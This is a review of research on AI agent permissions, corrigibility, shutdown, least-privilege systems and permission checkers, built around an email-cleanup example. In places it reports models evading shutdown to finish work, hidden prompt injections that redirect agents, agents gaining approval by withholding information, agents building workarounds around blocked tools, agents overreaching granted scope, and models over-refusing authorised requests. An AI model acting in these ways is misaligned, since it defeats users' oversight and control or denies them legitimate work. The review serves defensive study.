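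The critics have the better argument about permissions. A user restricts deletion because the agent might have misjudged what they want, so a safeguard that works only when the agent has judged correctly will fail when the user needs it. But the defenders are right that uncertainty is useful while an agent is learning. A new mailbox agent that gives its user's refusals proper weight will do much less damage than one that starts with a fixed goal.

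### Obeying or inferring

If agents can be wrong in ways they can't detect, people might prefer agents that always obey. Milli and colleagues worked out what people would lose by this. In their model, a person gives an order in each round, and the agent either follows it or does what it infers the person really wants. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the agent tries to learn the weights from the orders.

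If the agent's model is correct, the best agent that infers what the person wants never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the agent can eventually gain by inferring, but the more slowly it learns, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what the person wants. For example, an agent that knew which newsletters its user valued could keep one that the user had accidentally told it to delete.

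Missing features can reverse this result. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, agents that lacked some features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient agent. Agents with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still eventually reached the maximum benefit. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

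An agent may disobey a sensible order because its model leaves out a feature the user cares about. Suppose a mailbox agent assumes that users care only about tidiness, to varying degrees, and its user tells it to delete half the newsletters. Deleting them all is better if tidiness is good, and deleting none is better if it is bad. No weight on tidiness makes deleting half the single best option, so the agent treats the order as an error. Milli and colleagues prove that an agent that infers what its user wants will never follow an order unless some weighting of the features in its model makes that order the single best option.

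They also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order were its only evidence of what the person wants. An agent that acts on the single explanation that best fits the orders should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

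Carey describes an agent that would pass this kind of check and still do damage. It can't tell a good action from a bad one because its model records both as the same action. For example, a mailbox agent might log both "archive" and "delete" as "remove from inbox". After watching its user archive ten newsletters and predicting each removal correctly, it would have an excellent record by its own standard and would start deleting newsletters with high confidence.

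### Reasons to defer that might last

People often know things that their agents don't, and some of these things change over time. A user who decided this morning to look for a new job may want the recruitment newsletters they were happy to lose last week. Assistance games usually treat preferences as fixed, which makes it easier for an agent to run out of things to learn. An agent that expected its user's wishes to change would become less sure of them between tasks, so it would have a reason to ask again. This helps only with the kinds of change that the agent's model includes.

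A designer could also cap the agent's confidence. With the usual mailbox payoffs and a user who errs 5% of the time, an agent whose confidence can never exceed 95% always does better by asking. But the cap has to suit the stakes. If the penalty for a mistaken deletion were 2 points instead of 20, the agent would stop benefiting from asking at about 79% confidence, and a cap of 95% would have no effect. No cap on confidence would restrain Carey's faulty agent either.

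A more promising idea is for the agent to learn that people value deference in its own right. Suppose it is completely sure that the user wants the messages deleted, and the user errs 5% of the time. Asking is then worth 9.5 on average, and acting alone is worth 10. If the user values having the final say at more than 0.5, the agent should ask, and learning more about the user will only confirm this. Emily had asked only for suggestions, so she presumably valued the final say at more than 0.5.

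*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar argument about off switches. A request to shut down is credible evidence of what someone wants, so an agent that cares about people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between complying with the request and dodging it. Some earlier theorems about shutdown describe the agent's preferences before anyone has made a request, so they don't account for this evidence. The argument is much weaker for an agent that cares little about human preferences or is badly confused about them.

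Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a reason to doubt that training will reliably teach agents to value people's authority. Designers mostly train agents on the welfare they can measure, and the value of keeping the decision in human hands is hard to measure, so agents may not learn it. An agent that hasn't learned it and regards its goal as settled treats a possible veto purely as an expected loss, equal to the chance of a veto multiplied by the loss it would cause. In the mailbox case, that is 5% of 10, or 0.5.

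The agent can reduce this loss without touching the off switch, by making a refusal less likely. It can do good work and show the user exactly what it plans to delete, or it can ask "Shall I finish tidying up?" without mentioning the receipts. Clark calls the first trust and the second capture. Both produce the same log of approvals, and Clark argues that an agent whose goal is only the user's welfare has no reason of its own to prefer trust.

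### Designs in which deference doesn't depend on uncertainty

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into the goal itself. The agent receives five separate scores, for deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease in that order. The score for deferring is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits, and −1 if it acts alone or shuts itself down. If the value of the task always lies between −B and B, one of the conditions on the weights is

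2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The left side is what the agent loses by not waiting. The right side is the most it could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task combined. No probability appears in the condition, so the agent waits whether it is 50%, 99% or 100% sure of what the user wants.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, leave the switch working and tell the truth, no matter how error-prone the user is. The proof assumes the scores measure what they are supposed to. If the agent has learned them imperfectly, the bound on its chance of breaking a rule grows in proportion to the error.

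To prove that the user also benefits, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant user who stops every action they should expect to be worse than stopping. This agent waits for approval of everything it does, so prompt fatigue makes such vigilance unlikely.

Nayebi's guarantee for tasks with many steps is much weaker than it first appears, because it can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. This factor is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it comes one step later. The guarantee requires a safety margin for the fourth score that is smaller than α₄ but larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. That total is more than 4α₄, which gives the limit of 1/9. An agent that gives so little weight to later payoffs could hardly plan how to clear a mailbox. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent an attacker might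 have altered, whether it will ever break the rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes changing the structure of the agent's preferences instead. Benavoli and colleagues summarise two results that motivate this. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed, or prefers it not to be, will try to influence whether people press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley's solution is an agent with incomplete preferences, which can rank outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time but has no preference between running longer and shutting down sooner.

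Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra dollar, but an extra dollar won't settle the choice for someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law. This difference matters in one of Carey's examples, where the designers make the agent indifferent by rewarding it for shutting down with as much as it expected to earn by continuing. The agent then avoids the shutdown button whenever doing so brings even a trivial benefit, which wouldn't sway an agent that lacked a preference. However, Thornley's proposal assumes that training can produce and maintain this lack of preference, and the agent still needs some rule for choosing between options it can't rank.

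Benavoli and colleagues allow the person's preferences to be incomplete. Developers commonly train language models by making people pick the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare a tidy inbox with a complete record may choose differently on different days. The agent sees this as error, and a fully certain agent then has no reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people can say they can't compare the options, a rational person no longer looks irrational, and the agent can never do better than to defer.

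In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues had agents infer a person's preferences from 30 error-prone choices. An agent that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only roughly.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction strict priority instead of relying on uncertainty. The agent compares options by their value for the task only if they comply with the instruction equally well. Rewarding obedience with a bonus is less reliable because it is hard to choose a large enough bonus. If an agent earns 100 points for obeying a shutdown instruction and 10 for each job it completes, it obeys when nine jobs are at stake but not when eleven are. Benavoli and colleagues prove that strict priority makes an agent obey shutdown instructions and still pursue its task at other times.

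Their proof assumes that the person's preference about shutdown doesn't depend on the task and that the person gives the instruction without error. Strict priority also works best for rules with a clear meaning and predictable consequences. An agent that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to get coffee, since every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. "Never delete mail without approval" is more suitable, because software can check whether the agent complied.

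*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for changing almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. The method lets the agent reject an update to its goal without giving anything up, and bases its reward on what it would expect to earn if it had rejected the update this way. The agent then gains nothing from avoiding the update in ways that require a sacrifice, and a small bonus for accepting updates gives it a reason not to reject them. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, which describes the same method, reports preliminary support from experiments in simple grid worlds.

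### What follows for permissions

These arguments concern agents that calculate what a user's answer is worth to them. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the usual methods of training modern AI systems offer no obvious way to include uncertainty about a person's goals, although Russell expects that future systems may combine those methods with more programmable ones. Current models can still fail to defer for other reasons. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models were warned that starting their next task would lead to a shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown to finish their work. For most models, an instruction to allow the shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence. The experiment didn't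 test whether confidence about the user's wishes was the cause.

A designer therefore can't count on a confident agent to defer, whichever explanation is right. Suppose a mailbox agent reports that it is 99% sure, and its user errs 5% of the time. If the 99% is accurate, forcing the agent to ask loses the user about 0.3 points per decision. If the agent's model is faulty, and users in such cases want the messages deleted only 20% of the time, forcing it to ask gains the user about 15 points. Requiring the agent to ask is therefore worthwhile if more than about 2% of its 99% reports come from a faulty model. The agent can't estimate that share reliably, because it may have no sign that its model is faulty.

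This is a strong argument against loosening an agent's limits when it becomes more confident. A rule that waived approval above 98% confidence would remove the external check just after the agent had lost its own reason to ask. Both safeguards would then depend on the same model of what the user wants, so they would fail together if that model was wrong.

The case for tightening limits as confidence rises is weaker. If users actually want the deletion in a fraction q of cases, forcing the agent to ask gains 19(1 − q) − 0.5q points on average. This falls as q rises, so tightening makes sense only if the agent is right less often when it reports higher confidence. An overconfident agent can still be right more often when it reports higher confidence. If it is right 80% of the time when it reports 90%, and 85% of the time when it reports 99%, asking gains 3.4 points in the first case and only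 2.4 in the second. A rule that tightened with confidence could also teach an agent to understate how sure it was, if training rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly.

An agent's fading deference does support tightening its permissions in one limited sense. At 80% confidence, a well-built mailbox agent asks without being told to, so requiring approval changes nothing, but at 99% it asks only if it has to. A designer who has relied on the agent's own caution therefore needs to replace it with an enforced check as the agent learns. Requiring approval from the start has the same effect and doesn't depend on judging the agent's confidence correctly. It also covers agents like Carey's, which ignore people while still unsure.

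A limit that is fixed in this sense can still change for other reasons. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that a mandate is "not only an inferred preference". If a user tells the agent to delete newsletters without asking, the agent gains that permission, but it doesn't gain it by inferring that the user would agree. A good record could also justify more freedom, if the user judges how the deletions turned out. Counting how often the agent predicted the user's choices would not be enough, since the agent that confused archiving with deleting predicted them perfectly.

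## Narrowing permissions once the task is known

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent's permissions should shrink once it has a particular task, however sure it is of what the user wants, because access the task doesn't need can only do harm. An agent clearing out newsletters doesn't need to be able to send mail or delete tax records, and a bug, a misreading or a malicious email could make it misuse either ability.

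In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes this rule alongside their advice that "the default situation is lack of access". Coding agents routinely reverse that default. Once installed, they inherit the user's access to files, passwords and network connections, and then read text written by strangers.

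The usual ways of applying the principle suit people better than agents. Companies often review an employee's access once a quarter, as Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare. But an agent may exist for only a few minutes. Permissions also tend to be too coarse. OAuth, the standard that lets one web service act for a user on another, might let an agent transfer money when its task is only to send Bob $100. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues use this example in *PAuth* to argue that permissions should cover specific operations.

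*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a designer can narrow access. A mailbox agent could see only the mail tools, use the delete tool only at the deletion step, and delete only the 400 newsletters. It could receive subject lines instead of full messages, and it could give any helper agent less access than its own. Some of these limits make it harder to do the job well. Withholding the full text protects the user's privacy, but it also keeps the agent from spotting a receipt at the bottom of a mailing.

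Access can also last too long. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), a coding agent has to copy a timeout setting from one file to another. It needs the second file only briefly, but an ordinary list of allowed files would leave that file accessible for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the second file when the agent reaches that step and revokes it afterwards.

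### How IntentCap builds a grant

Zheng and colleagues call their system of short-lived, task-specific grants IntentCap. In their main example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two selected PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue, a kind of task report, in a named repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to create the issue in "attacker/repo" instead. A list of approved websites wouldn't stop this, because the attacker's repository is on GitHub too. Even without an attacker, the agent can create the issue in the wrong repository if it mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

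IntentCap prevents both by deciding which source of information may fill in which part of an action:

| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, chosen objects, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository org/proj |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool descriptions | The form of a call and the credentials it uses | How to create an issue |
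| The running environment | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

No source can fill in a part that belongs to another. The PDFs can therefore affect the text of the issue but not where it goes. The system works in four steps:

1. A labeller sorts each input by where it came from. The user's messages count as the user's intent, and anything a tool returns counts as an observation. If the origin is unclear, as with a document the user pasted into a message, the text can't supply any part that confers authority.
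2. An intent issuer collects the user's explicit choices, such as selected files, named destinations and approvals. These set the most the agent may do.
3. A language model drafts a lease, which is a grant for one operation on one object, with set arguments, an expiry time and a limit on its use. The lease may cover less than the user authorised but never more.
4. A checker, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, confirms that every part came from the right source and that the lease stays within the user's limits. Only then does the action go ahead.

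In the example, the checker traces "org/proj" to the user's request and allows one issue, and then the lease expires. It finds nothing in the request to support "attacker/repo", so it denies that call even if the language model proposed it.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on events replayed from four existing benchmarks. It accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that it should have refused, and in a separate test it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. Keeping the sources apart was essential. When the researchers merged all four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94%. When they merged only two, it wrongly accepted 43% to 50%, depending on the pair.

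They call this evaluation preliminary. Replaying recorded events shows whether the checker applies its rules correctly, but not whether a determined attacker could fool the labeller or how much the checks would slow down a working agent. The method works best when users make explicit choices. The request "Clear out the old newsletters" doesn't select specific messages, so the user might first have to tick the 400 newsletters, which is much of the work they wanted to avoid.

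### Rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an agent's permissions change as the agent learns more about the task. The system's policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to Alice. The system checks every tool call against the list and blocks any call that no rule allows.

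In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. It finds that it must summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes allowing three more tools. The agent then looks up the account name, and the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

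Progent has to distinguish the useful changes from the harmful one, although all of them come from text the agent has read. It uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to check whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't, so it doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. If the new policy would allow such a call, someone must approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. Limiting Slack messages to one account needs no approval, but adding the three tools or the power to forward mail would. Swapping one permission for another also counts as an expansion, so an agent can't trade access to the newsletters for access to the tax folder without approval.

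The agent in this example went from one permitted tool to four as its task became clearer. An agent that starts with almost no access will gain permissions as it learns what the user wants, while one that starts with access to the whole mailbox will lose them. Ideally, both end up with the same permissions. Progent treats adding permissions differently from removing them because a mistaken removal only interrupts the work, while a mistaken addition can put the user's data at risk.

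On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material agents read, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, written from the user's request alone, brought the rate down to 2.5%. Only 6% of later policy changes expanded the agent's permissions. In the main test, the system approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded.

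*AGENTCAP* issues a signed token for each approved action. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The recipient's name must be supported by a trusted source, such as the user's request, so a name that appears only in a suspicious document isn't enough. If the agent passes a token to a helper, the helper can't add permissions to it or extend its time limit.

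On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents completed 78% of ordinary tasks under *AGENTCAP*, 68% under Progent and about 81% with no protection. The two systems stopped a similar share of attacks. Progent's policies often limited arguments to values that the language model writing them had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. Shi and colleagues had reported that Progent caused little loss of useful work in their own tests. The comparison also reflects who wrote the rules, since people wrote *AGENTCAP*'s in advance from descriptions of the tools and tasks, while a language model wrote Progent's as each task ran.

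*AGENTCAP* also reduces an agent's access when it misbehaves. By default, the agent's trust score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% of its current value after each anomaly, such as a denied request. The agent can no longer change anything after two anomalies in a row, and loses all access after three. It takes 79 normal actions to make up for one early anomaly. The score depends only on what the agent tried to do and how it turned out, not on confidence, so an honest agent that hits a badly written rule loses trust just as a compromised one does.

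### What automatic permission checkers miss

Commercial coding agents often leave approving actions to another language model. In what their makers call auto mode, this permission checker reads the user's request and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

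Each agent attempted 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or code branches. Every task came with a reference answer that listed what the agent was allowed to change. The agents also worked through 244 cases from AgentDojo, making 1,116 runs in all. The researchers recorded every action sent to a checker and the checker's decision, and used the reference answers to label each action as authorised or out of scope.

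On the maintenance tasks, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. Qwen Code's checker approved 80% and blocked 31%, and Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%. The Qwen Code and Codex checkers blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones, though the difference could be due to chance. None of the three checkers distinguished between the two kinds of action to a statistically significant degree. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged a different set of actions.

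In one request, the user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this restriction. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved. When the researchers added the restriction to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

Most of the errors were like this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the checkers had to infer limits they had not been given. A person who saw only the request might well have approved many of these actions too.

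Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify whose items the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the project. The checkers judged the same actions again, with and without this sentence. Their decisions vary from run to run, so the figures without the sentence differ slightly from those above.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
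|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which no change in strictness alone could have achieved. A stricter checker blocks more of everything.

Stronger models didn't help in the same way. A stronger model can infer more from a request, but not a rule that the request doesn't contain or imply. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's checker approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's approved 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the checker asked it to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in the AgentDojo cases, up from 23.

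Giving the checkers more context failed for a related reason. Across ten model settings, they missed 58% of out-of-scope actions with basic information, 62% when they could also read what the agent's tools had returned, and 59% when they also knew each item's current owner and status. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the user has said to leave colleagues' files alone. Once the researchers stated the scope, the checkers missed 9%, and only 1% with the same extra information. This information was especially useful for checking job cancellations, because the command contains only an ID number and the checker has to look up whose job it is.

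Some checkers also approved actions they had rated as poorly authorised. Codex's checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the effects were small or reversible. Emily's agent made a similar mistake when it deleted promotions she had only asked it to list. Low risk is a good reason to worry less about an action, but it doesn't mean the user has allowed it.

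Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When they repeated the 128 maintenance tasks with the extra sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to files it couldn't change.

These results are probably an upper limit on how much a scope statement can help. The researchers took the statements from the reference answers, so every one was complete and correct. A real user might mention colleagues' files but forget a shared project. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately unclear about scope, so ordinary requests may cause fewer errors.

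Models can also become too cautious when they receive information about permissions. *SudoBench* (2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios in an imaginary consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair use the same prompt, but the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other, depending on who is asking or where the request came from. *SudoBench* reports that models rarely got both right without information about permissions and did so about half the time with it. When models could see where each instruction came from, they refused 91% of unauthorised requests but carried out only 58% of authorised ones. The share of authorised requests they carried out fell to 54% when they received the full authorisation details, because they sometimes misread the list of permissions.

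### Whether models can find the minimum themselves

If users don't specify limits, an agent might work out the smallest set of permissions it needs. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) test this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic tasks. A model reads the instruction, examines the computer's files and decides which ones the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the permissions counted as correct, and automated tests check whether the agent can finish the job and whether an attack would succeed.

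Leading models often left out access the task needed and granted access it didn't need, sometimes to sensitive files. More reasoning didn't fix this, but it made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, with some granting too much access and others too little.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) concludes from this that authority can't be placed on a single scale from cautious to permissive. That is a problem for any rule that widens or narrows a whole grant according to a single confidence score. Suppose a mailbox agent needs to reach the promotions folder but can't open it, and can delete messages in the school folder when it shouldn't. Widening its access leaves the school bulletins exposed, and narrowing it still keeps the agent out of the promotions folder. The agent needs a grant that lets it open the promotions folder but not delete school messages.

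Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first imagines carrying out the task and lists everything it would need, then reviews each item and removes any that are unsupported or too sensitive. On tasks involving sensitive files, this improved success by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

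Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, studied agents that use "skills", which are written instructions for a type of job, including what it covers and which tools to use. They gave ten models requests involving email, online shopping and files. Many requests let the model choose between a narrow option and a broader, often more convenient one. In the first test, the model chose a skill. In the second, it received the right skill and chose tools from all those available.

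The models failed on 36–53% of requests in the first test and 45–67% in the second, mostly by choosing more power than they needed. When choosing skills, they failed on only 3–17% of requests that made the necessary authority fairly explicit, but on 75–87% of those whose wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all eight settings, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most.

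FORTIS counts a tool selection as a failure if it includes a single unnecessary tool, even a fairly harmless one, but it doesn't count an incomplete selection as a failure. Li and colleagues conclude that models err towards more privilege and "never toward less", but their figures don't support the second part. In the tool test, between 17% and 29% of each model's answers were neither correct nor counted as failures, which means they left out something the task required. FORTIS's results therefore show, as AuthBench's do, that models make both kinds of error.

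The second test also seems to conflict with the permission-checker study's findings on scope statements. The models in FORTIS could see the skill's limits and still exceeded them, while the coding agents stayed within the scope they were given. This may be because Yang and colleagues put one specific sentence in the user's request, whereas the limits in FORTIS were part of a document several hundred words long. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so neither shows how reliably agents obey written limits in general.

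Training can help a model limit the permissions it grants and uses. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an agent gave a helper the whole folder of satellite images and three tools for searching and reading it. After training, it gave the helper only the three files it needed and one tool for reading them, and the task still succeeded. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks. On similar tasks, the share of runs in which it used excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, but on the FORTIS tool test, overreach fell only from 43% to 41%. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside external limits rather than in place of them.

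Experiments can also identify unnecessary permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. This suits programming, where tests are common, but there is no standard test for whether an agent deleted the right newsletters. A permission unused in one run might also be essential in another, when something goes wrong.

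### What tight limits cost

Strict limits can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this with Boundary-Bench, which runs existing programming tasks under different security policies. They tested 12 agents on 89 tasks, three times each. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only approved websites, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. The agents learned of these limits only from error messages.

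Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. The agent built on Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. The policy made seven tasks impossible. Excluding those tasks, success rates fell by between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

The agents rarely gave up. About 59% of the additional failures came from running out of time and 37% from finishing with a wrong answer. In 200 restricted runs that the researchers read closely, almost all of the extra effort went into building workarounds, such as assembling a blocked tool from its source code. The experiment gave agents no way to ask for a missing permission, and being able to ask might have saved much of this effort.

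These figures don't measure how much fitting permissions to each task would lower success, because the policy was the same for every task. They do suggest when the drop would be large. The policy broke the standard solution to 32 of the tasks that were still possible, and success on those fell from 70% to 55%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell only from 74% to 72%, which may be chance. Narrowing permissions should therefore lower success little if the grant includes everything the task needs, but could lower it a lot if the grant leaves something out. AuthBench suggests that models will often leave something out.

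An agent whose permissions are too narrow needs some way to get more. Progent asks for approval during the task, which interrupts the user but lets the work continue. PORTICO allows extra access only under rules written before the task began. Silverlock is stricter, because a running task can lose access but never gain it, and an agent that needs more must start a newly authorised task. Administrators can then use records of failed work to widen permissions for future tasks. According to Silverlock, repeated denials alone don't justify this, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

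### A narrow grant for the wrong task

A misunderstanding can produce a grant that is narrow but wrong. Suppose the mailbox agent takes "old" to mean older than a month, when the user meant older than a year. It receives permission to delete only the 400 messages that fit its reading, and every deletion passes the check. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to allow too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated request can produce a broader grant than the user intended.

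The narrow grant still limits the damage to those 400 messages, even if an attacker takes over the agent halfway through. But it doesn't make the agent any more likely to have understood the request. An agent that is 90% sure of its reading before receiving the grant should be 90% sure afterwards.

Limiting what the agent can do to messages can help even when it has chosen the wrong ones. If it can archive newsletters but not delete them, the user can recover any that it misjudged. A user who did want them deleted has to do that later, but this small extra step is worthwhile if the agent was unsure what the user wanted.

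## Setting a confidence threshold for acting without asking

Suppose the mailbox agent has permission to delete 400 newsletters and nothing else. Its designer still has to decide whether it must ask before deleting them. One option is a confidence gate, which lets the agent act without asking when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much a question burdens the user, which was assumed to be zero in the off-switch game. Anthropic says of its own agents that stopping at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes them useful, while always pushing ahead risks misreading what the user intended.

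### When a question costs more than it saves

Let c be the cost of asking, L the loss from a wrong action and p the agent's confidence that the user wants the action. Assume for now that the user always answers correctly. If the user wants the deletion, it happens whether or not the agent asks, so the benefit of a correct deletion drops out of the comparison. If the user doesn't want it, asking prevents a loss of L. Asking therefore saves (1 − p) × L on average and costs c, and the agent should act alone when

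p > 1 − c/L

With the usual mailbox loss of 20 and a loss of 1 for asking a question, the threshold is 95%. If the messages include the only copies of documents the user needs for a court case, the loss from a mistake might be 1,000, and the threshold rises to 99.9%. A correct deletion is worth 10, which sets a lower threshold at 10% confidence. Below it, the answer is so likely to be "no" that the agent should leave the mail alone without asking.

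As in the off-switch game, a user who sometimes errs is less worth asking, so the threshold falls:

| Loss from a mistaken action | Threshold, user always right | Threshold, user wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easily undone) | 50% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 92.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.84% |

The threshold depends far more on the stakes than on the user's errors. An agent that is 97% sure the user wants something deleted should delete ordinary newsletters without asking, but ask before deleting the court documents. A single threshold for every action would be too strict for the newsletters or too loose for the court documents.

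If the user also places a value v on having the final say, the threshold becomes 1 − (c − v)/L. If v is at least c, no level of confidence justifies acting alone, so the case for a confidence threshold is strongest for chores the user would prefer not to be asked about.

### Users who stop reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that repeated prompts wear down a user's attention. It explains why the company stopped asking most users to approve its coding agent's actions one by one. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That could mean that nearly all the commands were fine, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session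 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't harm anything of their own, and people may be more careful with their own files. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since five in six testers approved the command even at the start of a session.

With a user this inattentive, asking is never the best choice in the mailbox example. Suppose the user approves every deletion they want and catches 13.6% of those they don't. A question then prevents, on average, only 2.7 of the 20 points at stake in a mistaken deletion, so asking beats deleting without asking only when the agent's confidence is below about 63%. At or below that level, leaving the mail alone is better than asking and deleting if the user approves. The agent should therefore delete when it is more than two-thirds sure and otherwise do nothing.

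The user's attention depends partly on what they have to approve. The same users who refused 3% of individual permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Plans may need changing more often than single commands, but the gap suggests that people read some of what an agent puts in front of them. The mailbox agent could ask one question about all 400 messages, with the school bulletins at the top of the list. The loss from asking would then be 1, or a little more if the list takes a while to read. Asking about each message separately would raise that loss to 400, twenty times the possible loss from the mistake itself.

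Users who tire of prompts also turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to approve shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. If a designer sets the threshold too high, the agent may therefore end up acting without asking, however unsure it is.

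Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions this had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the change may just be people adjusting a default setting that required approval for everything.

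Watching an agent works when the user can intervene before it does damage or undo the damage afterwards. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classification. Permanently deleting email is one of these irreversible actions. Summer Yue was paying attention to her inbox and still couldn't use her phone to stop her agent.

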